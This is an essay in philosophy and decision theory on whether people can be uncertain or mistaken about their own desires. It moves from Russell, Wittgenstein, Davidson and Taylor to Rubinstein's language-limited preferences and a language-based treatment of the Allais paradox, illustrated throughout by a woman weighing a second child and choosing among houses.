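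Russell drew his evidence from animals and from psychoanalysis. A bird building its first nest cannot foresee the chicks, yet each thing it does helps to rear them. Psychoanalysts' patients sincerely name one aim while acting in ways that would achieve another. Russell thought such people were usually unaware of their desires rather than hiding them from themselves. People who punish criminals may believe they want to reform them when they really want to hurt them. They may simply never have discovered this impulse, just as they may never have learned a particular mathematical theorem.

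Russell calls a desire conscious if the person has a true belief about what will end the discomfort, and unconscious if she has a false belief or none. People are seldom wrong about what will satisfy hunger, but Russell expected those with little experience of satisfying sexual desire to make mistakes about it. People who habitually suppress an impulse also never learn what it would have led to.

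On this theory, Katherine's uncertainty is easy to model. "I want a second child" amounts to a prediction that having one would end her restlessness, so her credence is about an ordinary causal fact, like a doctor's credence that a drug will stop a pain. But to calculate an average, she also needs to know how much better one outcome would be than another, and Russell offers no way to measure that.

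Russell also noticed that believing one has a desire tends to create it. In his example, a man whose lover has left him wants revenge, but he is too vain to admit how hurt he is and considers himself too civilised for revenge. He feels restless, decides that he wants to travel round the world, and then really does want to. This "secondary" desire is strong enough to send him abroad, but his travels disappoint him until he hears that someone has jilted his former lover in turn, and then he finds them delightful.

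Katherine could make the same kind of mistake. If she misreads a longing for her son's infancy as a wish for a second child, she may start to want the child as well. Her growing eagerness would seem to confirm her reading, although the mistake produced it, and having the child would not end the original longing. Credences about desires can therefore change the desires themselves, unlike credences about traffic, which do not change how many cars are on the road. A model can allow for this by treating her beliefs as one cause of her desires and by including how well each outcome would satisfy both the longing and the new desire.

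### Wittgenstein's punch

Ludwig Wittgenstein, Russell's former student, attacked the theory in notes he wrote around 1930. Kenny describes the objection in *Wittgenstein*. Suppose a man wants to eat an apple, and someone punches him in the stomach so hard that he loses his appetite. The punch ended his search for an apple, so on Russell's theory, the punch was what he wanted all along. Wittgenstein thought this was as foolish as saying that someone has carried out an order just because what he did pleased the person who gave it.

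*Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (Griffin, 2015) points out that Russell had himself made a similar objection to William James, who explained knowledge partly by what an idea leads to. In 1913, Russell replied with the case of a man who sets out to look for his dog in the next street and falls into a coal-cellar, where the dog has also fallen. He finds the dog, but he did not know where it was. Griffin adapts the example to desire by removing the dog from the cellar. The fall still ends the man's search, although he did not want to fall.

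Baumann thinks Russell could answer part of the objection by distinguishing between a desire being satisfied and a desire merely ending. A desire can end because someone gives up on it, as when a diner resigns himself to not having spaghetti carbonara. For the desire to be satisfied, the result must also be pleasant, and the person's own efforts must have brought it about. This excludes the punch, and also the pleasure someone feels because a stranger secretly drugged his coffee.

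Another repair would identify the desire with what such behaviour *usually* leads to. Searches for apples usually end with apples, not punches. Griffin objects that an observer using this rule must already know which behaviour counts as searching for an apple, and on Russell's theory he can learn that only from how the behaviour usually ends. The repair also misdescribes people who usually fail, since a police force that catches few criminals would count as wanting them to escape.

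In Griffin's simplest case, someone goes to a fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left and eats an apple. Up to that point, her movements could be exactly those of someone who wanted an apple from the start. The two people differ in what they were trying to get, which Russell's theory was supposed to explain.

Wittgenstein's main point was that a desire specifies its own object. If Katherine wants a second child, it follows from the description of her desire that having one would fulfil it. She does not have to wait and see whether the child makes her content. If she got a puppy instead and her restlessness went away, this would not prove that she had wanted a puppy. Wittgenstein observed that people sometimes say they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them. On Russell's theory, this remark would make no sense, because whatever satisfied them would be what they had wished for.

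If Wittgenstein is right, a consumer who learns how much she enjoys coffee does not learn from this what she wanted when she ordered it, though what she learns may affect what she wants next time.

### Why a feeling is not enough

Kenny explains why Wittgenstein thought we could not identify an expectation by attending closely to how it feels, which bears on whether Katherine could identify her desire that way. Suppose "the expectation that Lucy will come" were the name of a sensation. Someone who learned the name would still not know what it is to expect George, because she might feel delight at the thought of Lucy and nausea at the thought of George. Yet anyone who understands the first phrase can understand the same phrase with George's name in it. The feeling cannot explain this, but the sentence can, because it includes the name of the person expected. According to Kenny, Wittgenstein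 held that an expectation and its fulfilment "make contact" in language.

Kenny (1963), in *Action, emotion, and will*, rejected the idea that desires are private inner events that differ in how they feel. Their context and the activities that go with them help distinguish one desire from another. As Griffin reports, Kenny argued that discomfort could identify a desire only if each discomfort carried its own description. Wanting a banana would have to feel different from wanting an apple, which seems incredible. Kenny also called Russell's definition of a behaviour-cycle "wholly unusable", because one cycle can interrupt another. An observer would then have to identify the second cycle before the first, and so on without end. Griffin thinks this goes too far, since the observer only needs to know where the second cycle starts, but doubts that Russell's theory can supply even that.

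The pang Katherine feels as she folds her son's old clothes could accompany a wish for another child, a wish to have his infancy again or sadness about getting older, so she cannot tell from the pang alone what she wants. To tell these possibilities apart, she has to consider what she would do, what she would say and what she would count as getting what she wanted.

### Whether the objection rules out mistakes

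That a desire already specifies its object does not imply that the person who has it knows what the object is. A sealed letter already contains its message, but the person carrying it may not have read it. Baumann likewise concludes that Wittgenstein's view of what desires are about does not settle how well people know their desires.

Wittgenstein's remarks on the question vary. Baumann notes that at one point Wittgenstein treats "I know what I want" as a remark about grammar, which would make it a statement about how people use the word "want" and not a report of a discovery. Elsewhere Wittgenstein calls it either philosophers' nonsense or at any rate not something one can know without experience. If it were only a point of grammar, "I may be wrong about what I want" would be as odd as "I may be wrong about whom I am expecting to tea", and in many everyday cases it is.

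Wittgenstein also discussed people who say they feel a longing but do not know what they are longing for. One can describe such a person as having a longing with no object, much as someone may cry about nothing in particular, or as having a longing whose object she does not yet know. He accepted both descriptions but warned that the second uses "know" in a new way. To understand it, one has to ask what would count as getting to know the object.

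The choice between them affects what Katherine's credence means. If her longing has no object yet, her credence of 0.6 is not about what she wants now, though it could be a prediction of what she will want. If it has an unknown object, she could already be right or wrong. A defender of the models can take Wittgenstein's advice and say what would count as finding out. For example, she might find that she keeps returning to the thought of a second child, is glad when her partner agrees and is sorry when the plan falls through. Her credence is then about whether she is now disposed to react in this way.

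Ordinary thinking about desire also allows that people can be unsure what they want. Russell presented his theory as an alternative to common sense, which he took to say that desire is a conscious attitude towards an imagined end. Najjar, in *Russell's criticisms of "the common-sense view of desire"*, replies that this account of common sense is a straw man, since most people accept that someone may wander aimlessly without knowing what she wants, or make a wild guess at it. So one can reject Russell's theory and still think that people make mistakes about their desires.

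### Wanting something and expecting it to satisfy

Baumann tries to combine the two views. He agrees with Wittgenstein that a desire is for whatever would fulfil it, whether or not this brings satisfaction. But he thinks Russell was close to an important point about what a rational person can believe. "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" sounds nearly as odd as "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". The speaker may mean something harmless, for example that she is hungry enough for three apples. But if she means that the apple would not satisfy her in any way, it would be irrational for her to keep the wish.

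Baumann concludes that a rational person who believes she has a desire also believes that fulfilling it would be satisfying. He applies this to a drug addict who wants to stop. The addict believes he wants the drug, but also believes that, all things considered, taking it will leave him more dissatisfied than satisfied. According to Baumann, this makes the addict irrational.

The principle is too strong if "satisfying" means bringing relief, as it does for Russell. A mother may want her son to be happy after her death, although she knows she will not be there to feel relief. Baumann sometimes uses a broader test, asking whether the outcome would be satisfying or "choice-worthy in any way". That test covers the mother's desire, but it replaces relief with a judgement about value.

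Baumann's principle concerns full belief, and it allows someone who is unsure to have some credence that she wants a thing that would disappoint her. Katherine's credences might be:

| | A second child would satisfy her | It would not |
|---|---|---|
| She wants one | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| She does not want one | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Her credence that she wants a child is 0.6, and her credence that a child would satisfy her is 0.75. If she supposes that she wants one, she is about 92 per cent confident that it would satisfy her, so the two beliefs are linked much as Baumann suggests. But they can still support different decisions. Suppose the utilities are the usual 10 for her present family and 4 for a second child. If they depend on what she wants, averaging favours her present family by 4 to 2.4. If they depend on whether a child would satisfy her, averaging favours having one by 3 to 2.5. Anyone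 who models her uncertainty must therefore specify whether the utilities depend on what she wants or on what would satisfy her.

### A preference known only inwardly

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The sensation has no outward sign, and he cannot define "S" in words that others understand. He tries to give "S" a meaning by concentrating on the sensation, but the next time he writes it, he has no way to check that he is using it as he did before. Whatever seems right to the diarist will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to speak of being right here.

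The diary is the best-known part of the private language argument. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the biographer Ray Monk, who thinks the argument's target was a kind of language described by Russell, in which every word would be private to one person. The supplement also quotes Wittgenstein's remark that people judge whether someone is talking to himself by what he tells them and how he otherwise behaves. Wittgenstein questioned whether words for inner states could get their meaning from inner attention alone, but he did not deny that people have inner lives.

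Later philosophers built more general arguments on these remarks. In 1982, Saul Kripke interpreted them as part of a problem about what makes any use of a word correct, which he thought could be solved only by looking at a community of speakers. Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein meant this. Applying the diary example to preferences extends it further, since the example is about a sensation, not wanting or ranking things.

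Suppose Katherine had a preference that made no difference to what she would choose, say or imagine, or to any feeling she could describe. As with the diary, nothing would distinguish identifying the preference correctly from merely seeming to, so her credence about it could be neither right nor wrong. Her actual uncertainty is different because she can tell a friend about her envy, her daydreams and her reluctance to pack away the baby clothes, and the friend can suggest other explanations for them.

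The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that motherhood has made all her feelings more intense in exactly the same proportion. Her choices between gambles would not reveal such a change, and if she also spoke, cried and slept just as before, it would be very like the sensation that "S" was meant to name. The model could drop such possibilities and keep those that would make some difference she or others could notice.

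Some would reject even this restriction. A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that any check must end with something a person simply recognises, such as the look of a word in a dictionary. If people can trust recognition there, perhaps the diarist can trust it too. In that case, Katherine's feelings might have become more intense even if no one could confirm it. She would still have little use for the hypothesis, since she could not collect evidence about it.

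Wittgenstein also distinguished symptoms from criteria, which raises a question for all models of preference uncertainty. A symptom is something that experience has shown to accompany a condition, while a criterion is part of what people mean by the word for it. An inflamed throat may be a symptom of a disease that doctors define by the presence of a certain bacillus. Katherine's envy is a symptom of wanting a child, and she can use it to revise her credence. But if everything she could ever notice were only a symptom, it would be unclear what it was a symptom of, so her credence needs some account of what it is to have the desire.

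### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson, who had run experiments on decision-making in the 1950s, argued that nobody can identify a person's desires one at a time. Her actions depend on her beliefs as well as her desires, and interpreting her remarks requires knowing what her words mean. Suppose a stranger will pay up to £3 for a ticket that wins a prize if it rains. She may value the prize at £10 and think the chance of rain is 30 per cent, or value it at £5 and think the chance is 60 per cent. She may also have misread "rain" as "ruin". An interpreter has to work out her desires, her beliefs and the meanings of her words together, from many choices and remarks.

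He can do this only by assuming that she is largely consistent and mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining on her. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He later described how an interpreter might begin by observing which sentences a person would prefer to be true. Using a version of Jeffrey's decision theory, the interpreter would derive her credences and the strengths of her desires, and use these to work out what the sentences mean. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means and believes. If the same is true of desire, Katherine wants a second child if attributing that desire to her is part of the best overall interpretation of what she says and does.

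A person can be wrong about what she wants in particular cases. If she says she wants a second child but avoids every step towards having one and cheers up whenever the subject is dropped, an interpreter may do better to conclude that she does not want one. But she cannot be wrong about most of her desires, because the interpreter would then have too little agreement to identify any of them. In *First Person Authority* (1984), Davidson explained why people usually know their own minds better than others do. A listener has to work out what a speaker's words mean and may get it wrong, but the speaker cannot be systematically wrong about what her own words mean.

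Baumann mentions that a follower of Davidson might go further than calling a person irrational if she wants an apple but believes it would not satisfy her at all. On this view, she might be so hard to interpret that it would be wrong to credit her with these beliefs. Baumann does not rely on this stronger claim.

On Davidson's view, a credence about one's own utility function is a credence about which interpretation would best fit all the evidence. Katherine knows only some of that evidence. She does not know how she would react if her partner refused, or what she would choose if offered a house with an extra room. But if she chooses by averaging, her one-off choices would not show the interpreter that she is unsure.

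The best reply is that Davidson's interpreter has more evidence. He hears her say that she does not know whether she wants a second child, and he sees her give something up so that she can wait a year. To make sense of this, he has to attribute uncertainty to her. The candidate functions can then represent the ways her other choices, feelings and remarks might fit together once she had more evidence.

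Davidson also accepted that several interpretations might fit all the evidence equally well. He compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Choosing between utility functions that differ only in zero point and unit is just as harmless. But suppose two interpretations fit everything equally well, and one ranks a second child above her present family while the other ranks it below. Then no fact would make either ranking the true one, and it would be a mistake to divide her credence between them. A model could treat her preferences as incomplete and use a rule such as Horton and Ross's. She could still be unsure whether her preferences were indeterminate in this way.

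### Taylor on putting a desire into words

Davidson thinks words help an interpreter identify a desire, and Charles Taylor thinks they can also change it. In essays collected in *Human Agency and Language* (1985), Taylor calls people "self-interpreting animals" and argues that how someone describes an important desire, such as whether he sees it as noble or petty, is part of what the desire is. In one of his examples, a man fighting a craving for cream cake thinks giving in would be degrading, until someone persuades him that the only question is whether eating the cake or losing weight would satisfy him more. He no longer feels ashamed when he gives in, and the struggle itself has changed, not just his label for it.

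For Taylor, the new description alters the original desire, whereas the jilted lover's false belief in Russell's example creates a second desire and leaves the first in place. Taylor's view also differs from Moran's account of making up one's mind, because the man already has a vague sense of what matters to him and is trying to express it. And it goes beyond the claim that people construct preferences when an experimenter asks for a price, since a good description may take years to find.

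Taylor thinks a person can describe her own desires wrongly. She may use a description that flatters her or helps her avoid something painful, and later recognise that it was distorted. But she cannot correct the mistake by checking her description against a fixed desire, because how she describes the desire can change it.

Suppose Katherine thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants a second child, and that talking to either of two friends would settle her mind. The first friend would ask her to think about who her son will have when his parents are old. The second would ask what she has missed about her own life since he was born. If the conversations only revealed a desire she already had, each should have a 60 per cent chance of revealing that she wants a second child. But she may think she is 80 per cent likely to want one after talking to the first friend and 30 per cent likely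 after talking to the second. In that case, at least one of the conversations would influence what she wants or mislead her about it.

If Katherine treats these figures as forecasts of what she will want, they lead to strange advice. With the usual utilities, and assuming she acts on whatever desire she ends up with, talking to the first friend has an expected utility of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, and talking to the second has an expected utility of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2. She should then choose the second friend, because that conversation is more likely to give her a strong desire that she can easily satisfy. This might be prudent, but it is not a way to find out what she wants. By the same reasoning, she should adopt any description of herself that makes her easy to please.

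A better reply uses Taylor's own claim that some descriptions are more faithful than others. Katherine's credence could be about which description she would still accept after hearing both friends and considering what each had left out. She could be wrong about this now, even if she can find out only by trying the descriptions and even if trying them changes her somewhat. This gives the model a fact to work with if only one description would last. But if she could come to accept either, depending on which friend she talked to first, there is no single answer for her credence to be about.

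Taylor's argument is strongest for desires that express what sort of life someone wants. It is much less plausible for thirst or a preference between two jams, because describing these desires differently usually doesn't change them. Katherine's desire may be partly of each kind. Her longing to hold a newborn may be there however she describes it, while her wish for "a proper family" may depend on what she takes those words to mean.

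## How language limits the preferences an agent can state

Taylor thinks that putting a desire into words can change it. In *Economics and Language*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein (2000) proposes that the language people use also limits which preferences they can have, because people who deliberate often state their reasons in words, to themselves or to others.

Some preferences are easy to put into words. In Rubinstein's examples, someone may want as many guns as possible and care about food only after that, or may always spend 35 per cent of her income on food and the rest on guns. But Rubinstein says that no rule of behaviour in everyday language corresponds to a utility function such as log(x₁ + 1) × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two goods, even though the formula is short and economics textbooks use functions like it.

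### Definable preferences

In *Definable preferences* (1998), Rubinstein calls a preference definable in a language if a single formula of that language is true of exactly those pairs of options in which the agent prefers the first to the second. The simple language he studies has one basic sentence for each criterion, such as "x beats y on price" or "x beats y on safety". The agent can combine these sentences with words like "not", "and" and "or", but she cannot name particular options or say by how much one beats another.

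Suppose Katherine is looking at three houses. She wants space and wants to live near her parents, and she would travel up to ten minutes longer for one extra room. Her language lets her say which of two houses is bigger or nearer, or that they are equal in size or distance.

| House | Rooms | Minutes from her parents | 10 × rooms − minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Birch | 5 | 40 | 10 |
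| Cedar | 4 | 20 | 20 |

If she cared about space first and used nearness only to break ties, her preference would be definable by the formula "x is bigger than y, or they are equally big and x is nearer", which ranks Ash first, then Birch, then Cedar.

Her actual preference is not definable in this language. She ranks Ash above Cedar and Cedar above Birch. But Ash and Birch are both bigger and farther away than Cedar, so every sentence in the language that is true of Ash and Cedar is also true of Birch and Cedar. A formula that puts Ash above Cedar must therefore put Birch above Cedar too. In a language with numbers, "ten times the rooms minus the minutes" would define her preference.

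Rubinstein's main result is about formulas that are sure to give a transitive ranking, however the options compare on each criterion. If each criterion is an ordinary ranking, such a formula can say only that x beats y on every criterion on some list. (Some criteria may count in reverse.) Leaving reversed criteria aside, the proof goes roughly like this for someone choosing a car:

1. Call a set of criteria sufficient if she prefers x to y whenever x beats y on all of them. Suppose that price and safety are sufficient together, that safety and reliability are sufficient together, and that no single criterion is sufficient.
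2. Let x beat y on price and safety, and let y beat z on safety and reliability. She prefers x to y and y to z, so by transitivity she must prefer x to z.
3. All that follows about x and z is that x is safer, since z could still be cheaper and more reliable. Safety alone must therefore be sufficient, which contradicts the first step.
4. So there is only one smallest sufficient set, and she prefers x to y exactly when x wins on everything in it.

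This rules out preferring whichever car wins on most criteria, a rule that can produce circular preferences, as majority voting can. It also leaves her preferences incomplete. If price and safety are both on her list, and one car is cheaper and the other safer, she ranks neither above the other.

Rubinstein finds that if the language can express ties, and the ranking must be complete as well as transitive, only lexicographic preferences are definable. Someone with such preferences puts her criteria in order of priority and ranks two options by the first criterion on which they differ. In the house example, a formula must give the same verdict whenever one house is bigger and the other is nearer, so either the bigger house always ranks higher, the nearer house always ranks higher, or the two always tie. They can't always tie, because then Ash would tie with Cedar and Cedar with Birch, so Ash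 would have to tie with Birch, even though Ash is just as big as Birch and nearer.

Economists usually exclude lexicographic preferences from their models, but Rubinstein notes that by his standard they are probably the most natural ones. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, cites Gérard Debreu's proof that no utility function represents a lexicographic ranking of goods whose amounts vary continuously, so an agent with such a ranking who wanted to average her possible utilities would have none to average.

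Mandler also shows how much Rubinstein's result depends on the list of criteria. Any complete and transitive ranking is lexicographic over some series of yes-or-no questions. The series is often short, since ten questions are enough for a ranking with a thousand levels. Katherine could reach her ranking of the three houses by asking first whether each is within half an hour of her parents and then whether it has five rooms. So a small vocabulary can express a subtle preference if it contains the right questions. Finding them takes reflection, much like noticing that an option has parts.

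Rubinstein's other example uses an even more limited language. An employer compares candidates by their lists of past jobs, but knows nothing about the firms and can say only whether two entries are the same. Rubinstein proves that any preference definable in this language depends only on the pattern of repeats within each candidate's own list. The employer can favour people who rarely change jobs, but cannot favour someone for having worked at the same firms as another candidate.

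### Utilities that depend on descriptions

In standard game theory, a player's utility depends only on what the players do. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) makes it depend on a "situation", a complete and consistent description of the world in some language. A player can then prefer one state of the world to another only if that language can describe the difference.

In one example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. The language needs two sentences, "Bob proposes" and "Alice expects Bob to propose". Bob gets a utility of 1 if exactly one of them is true and 0 otherwise. If the language lacked the second sentence, he could not have this preference.

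The language can also be coarser than the one a person speaks. In a fuller version of the paper, Bjorndahl and colleagues describe a shopper whose utilities depend on whether a price is "about $290" or "about $300". If the second phrase covers everything from $300 up to $310, she does not care about the difference between $300 and $301, but $299 seems clearly better than $300. She still knows that $301 is more than $300, so Bjorndahl and colleagues distinguish the rich language in which she describes the world from the coarser one in which her utilities are defined.

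Imprecise descriptions raise a further problem because they can be true in many possible futures. Katherine's ranking of complete futures, for example, does not by itself determine how she ranks "Katherine has a second child". *Language-based Decisions* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent acts as if she first replaced an imprecise action with a definite one and then maximised expected utility. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (2026) considers how an agent's way of deriving a ranking of descriptions from a ranking of outcomes can change. It discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to reject a programme if they hear that 400 will die, and to choose it if they hear that 200 will survive. On this account, their stated preference may change even though their ranking of outcomes stays the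 same, because the wording changes how they use that ranking to rank descriptions.

### The Allais paradox

Bjorndahl and colleagues use a coarse language to explain the Allais paradox, which Cyert and DeGroot had hoped to explain by letting people learn their tastes. The paradox involves two choices, one between gambles 1a and 1b and the other between 2a and 2b:

| Gamble | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
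|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1b | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 2a | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 2b | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Most people choose 1a and 2b. No utility function fits both choices. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three results. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers 1a to 1b only if:

u(1) > 0.1 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives:

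0.11 × u(1) > 0.1 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

She prefers 2b to 2a only if:

0.1 × u(5) + 0.9 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives the first result with the inequality reversed, so the two preferences contradict each other.

Now suppose that her utilities depend on a language with only six words for probability. She treats each word as a single number, near the middle of the range it covers:

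| Actual probability | Word | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | certain | 1 |
| 95% to just under 100% | near certain | 0.975 |
| 85% to just under 95% | likely | 0.9 |
| Over 5% and up to 15% | unlikely | 0.1 |
| Over 0 and up to 5% | slight chance | 0.025 |
| 0 | no chance | 0 |

In this language, 10 and 11 per cent are both "unlikely", and 89 and 90 per cent are both "likely". Gambles 2a and 2b therefore differ only in the size of the prize, and she picks 2b. But the 1 per cent chance of nothing in 1b becomes a "slight chance", which counts as 2.5 per cent. With Bjorndahl and colleagues' utilities of 3 for $5 million, 1 for $1 million and −10 for nothing:

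1a: 1 × 1 = 1

1b: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.025 × (−10) = 0.95

So she picks 1a. With the actual probabilities, 1b would have been worth 1.09 and she would have picked it.

The calculation is flawed because the weights for 1b add up to 1.025, which makes the result depend on the arbitrary zero of the utility function. If we add 10 to all three utilities, 1a is worth 11 and 1b is worth 11.2, so she should pick 1b. Dividing the value of each gamble by the sum of its weights fixes this. On the original scale, 1b is then worth about 0.93, and 1a is better wherever the zero is. With this correction, the explanation works for anyone for whom going from $1 million to $5 million adds less than a quarter as much utility as going from nothing to $1 million.

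The boundaries between the words are also somewhat arbitrary. Bjorndahl and colleagues accept that someone who had just seen chances of 10.1 and 10.9 per cent might put 10 and 11 per cent in different categories. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) cites experimental evidence that the value of a gamble jumps when a result becomes certain, which fits the model. But the model also implies a jump at every other boundary, so a chance that rose from 5 to 6 per cent would count four times as much. Evidence of jumps at these other boundaries would support the explanation better than the Allais choices do, because the model was designed to fit those choices.

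### Acting on a ranking one cannot state

Suppose Katherine chooses Ash over Cedar, and would choose Cedar over Birch. When she tries to say what she prefers, she can think of only two answers, that space comes first or that nearness does. Putting space first is inconsistent with choosing Cedar over Birch, and putting nearness first is inconsistent with choosing Ash over Cedar. She may conclude that she is confused, although a simple trade-off between space and nearness explains both choices.

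If Rubinstein is right that language restricts the preferences a person can hold, the trade-off is not her preference, even though she acts on it. If it is her preference, she cannot reach all her preferences by deliberating in words. On the preference-first reading, it is natural to accept that she has a preference she cannot reach this way, because ranking the houses in this order is enough to have it. The deliberative reading gives some support to the view that the trade-off is not her preference, since she never consults a rule about rooms and minutes. But she does consult her wishes for space and for nearness, and may be unaware only of how she combines them. Osherson and Weinstein say in *Preference Based on Reasons* that the way reasons combine into a decision seems largely hidden from introspection.

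This matters for preference uncertainty because an agent can give credence only to possibilities she has thought of. If Katherine divides her credence between "space first" and "nearness first", she gives none to the trade-off, and she cannot discover by averaging that she has left it out.

Her choices may not reveal the omission either. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and gives 2 points to the best house under each, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Ash then averages 1.5, Cedar 1 and Birch 0.5. The trade-off gives the same order, so an observer could not tell whether she had a preference she could not state or was averaging over two that she could state.

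### When choices do not follow desires

A person may also know her desires and choose against them. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish mental preferences, which are a person's attitudes towards her options, from behavioural preferences, which are the ranking that her choices fit. They imagine someone who has a clear idea of what she desires but always picks the option that gives her the least utility, perhaps because she has a mental problem or follows a rule of thumb unrelated to her desires. An economist could derive a ranking from her choices because they are consistent, but it would be the reverse of her mental preferences. Rubinstein and Salant think it would be absurd to judge her well-being by that ranking.

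It is hard to believe that anyone could be like this in everything he does, and Davidson's interpreter would look for another account of what he wanted. A milder case is more plausible, such as someone who was once poor and always orders the cheapest dish, although she can now afford the others and knows she would enjoy them more.

The gap can also come from how a person describes the options to herself. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, someone receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the top one. An observer concludes that the chooser prefers that candidate, but the chooser has not read the files and likes to take whatever is on top. The observer must know how the chooser describes the options to himself before working out what he prefers.

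### Tastes without words

The main objection to Rubinstein is that people have tastes they cannot put into words. Bjorndahl and colleagues mention someone who prefers one ice cream in a blind tasting but cannot say what he likes about its taste. His preference differs from the sensation that Wittgenstein's diarist calls "S" because others can check whether he picks the same ice cream again. Bjorndahl and colleagues can allow for his preference because the language his utilities are attached to may contain descriptions that English lacks, but then it is no longer a language he deliberates in.

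Animals provide stronger evidence, since they make trade-offs without words. *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities identify biological sources of economic values in monkeys* reports that one monkey gave up 26 per cent of the drink on offer for 45 per cent more sugar, and 8 per cent for 33 per cent more fat. Katherine could not define this sort of preference in her language of "bigger" and "nearer".

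Rubinstein could reply that his proposal covers deliberate choices, in which a person states her considerations, rather than every regularity in behaviour. Someone who cannot describe a flavour can still say "I want the one I had yesterday" and reason from that. A person's language can also be limited for reasons other than a small vocabulary. Rubinstein suggests that she may lack the information to use a richer language, or may choose a simple rule because a complicated one is too much trouble.

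This is a reasonable defence, but it weakens the original claim. If the monkey's trade-offs are preferences, language limits only the preferences a person can state and argue from, not the ones she can have. Even a preference she can state may be less precise than Rubinstein's formulas, in which every basic sentence is either true or false. In a comment printed in Rubinstein's book, Barton Lipman points out that words like "tall" have no sharp boundary, and suggests that people may view the world vaguely, not just describe it vaguely. If Katherine wants a house "near" her parents, there may be no fact about whether 31 minutes away is near enough.

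Rubinstein's claim is more convincing for families and committees, whose members have to explain a rule to one another before they can follow it. If Katherine and her partner choose a house together, she can't ask him to apply a trade-off she can't describe.
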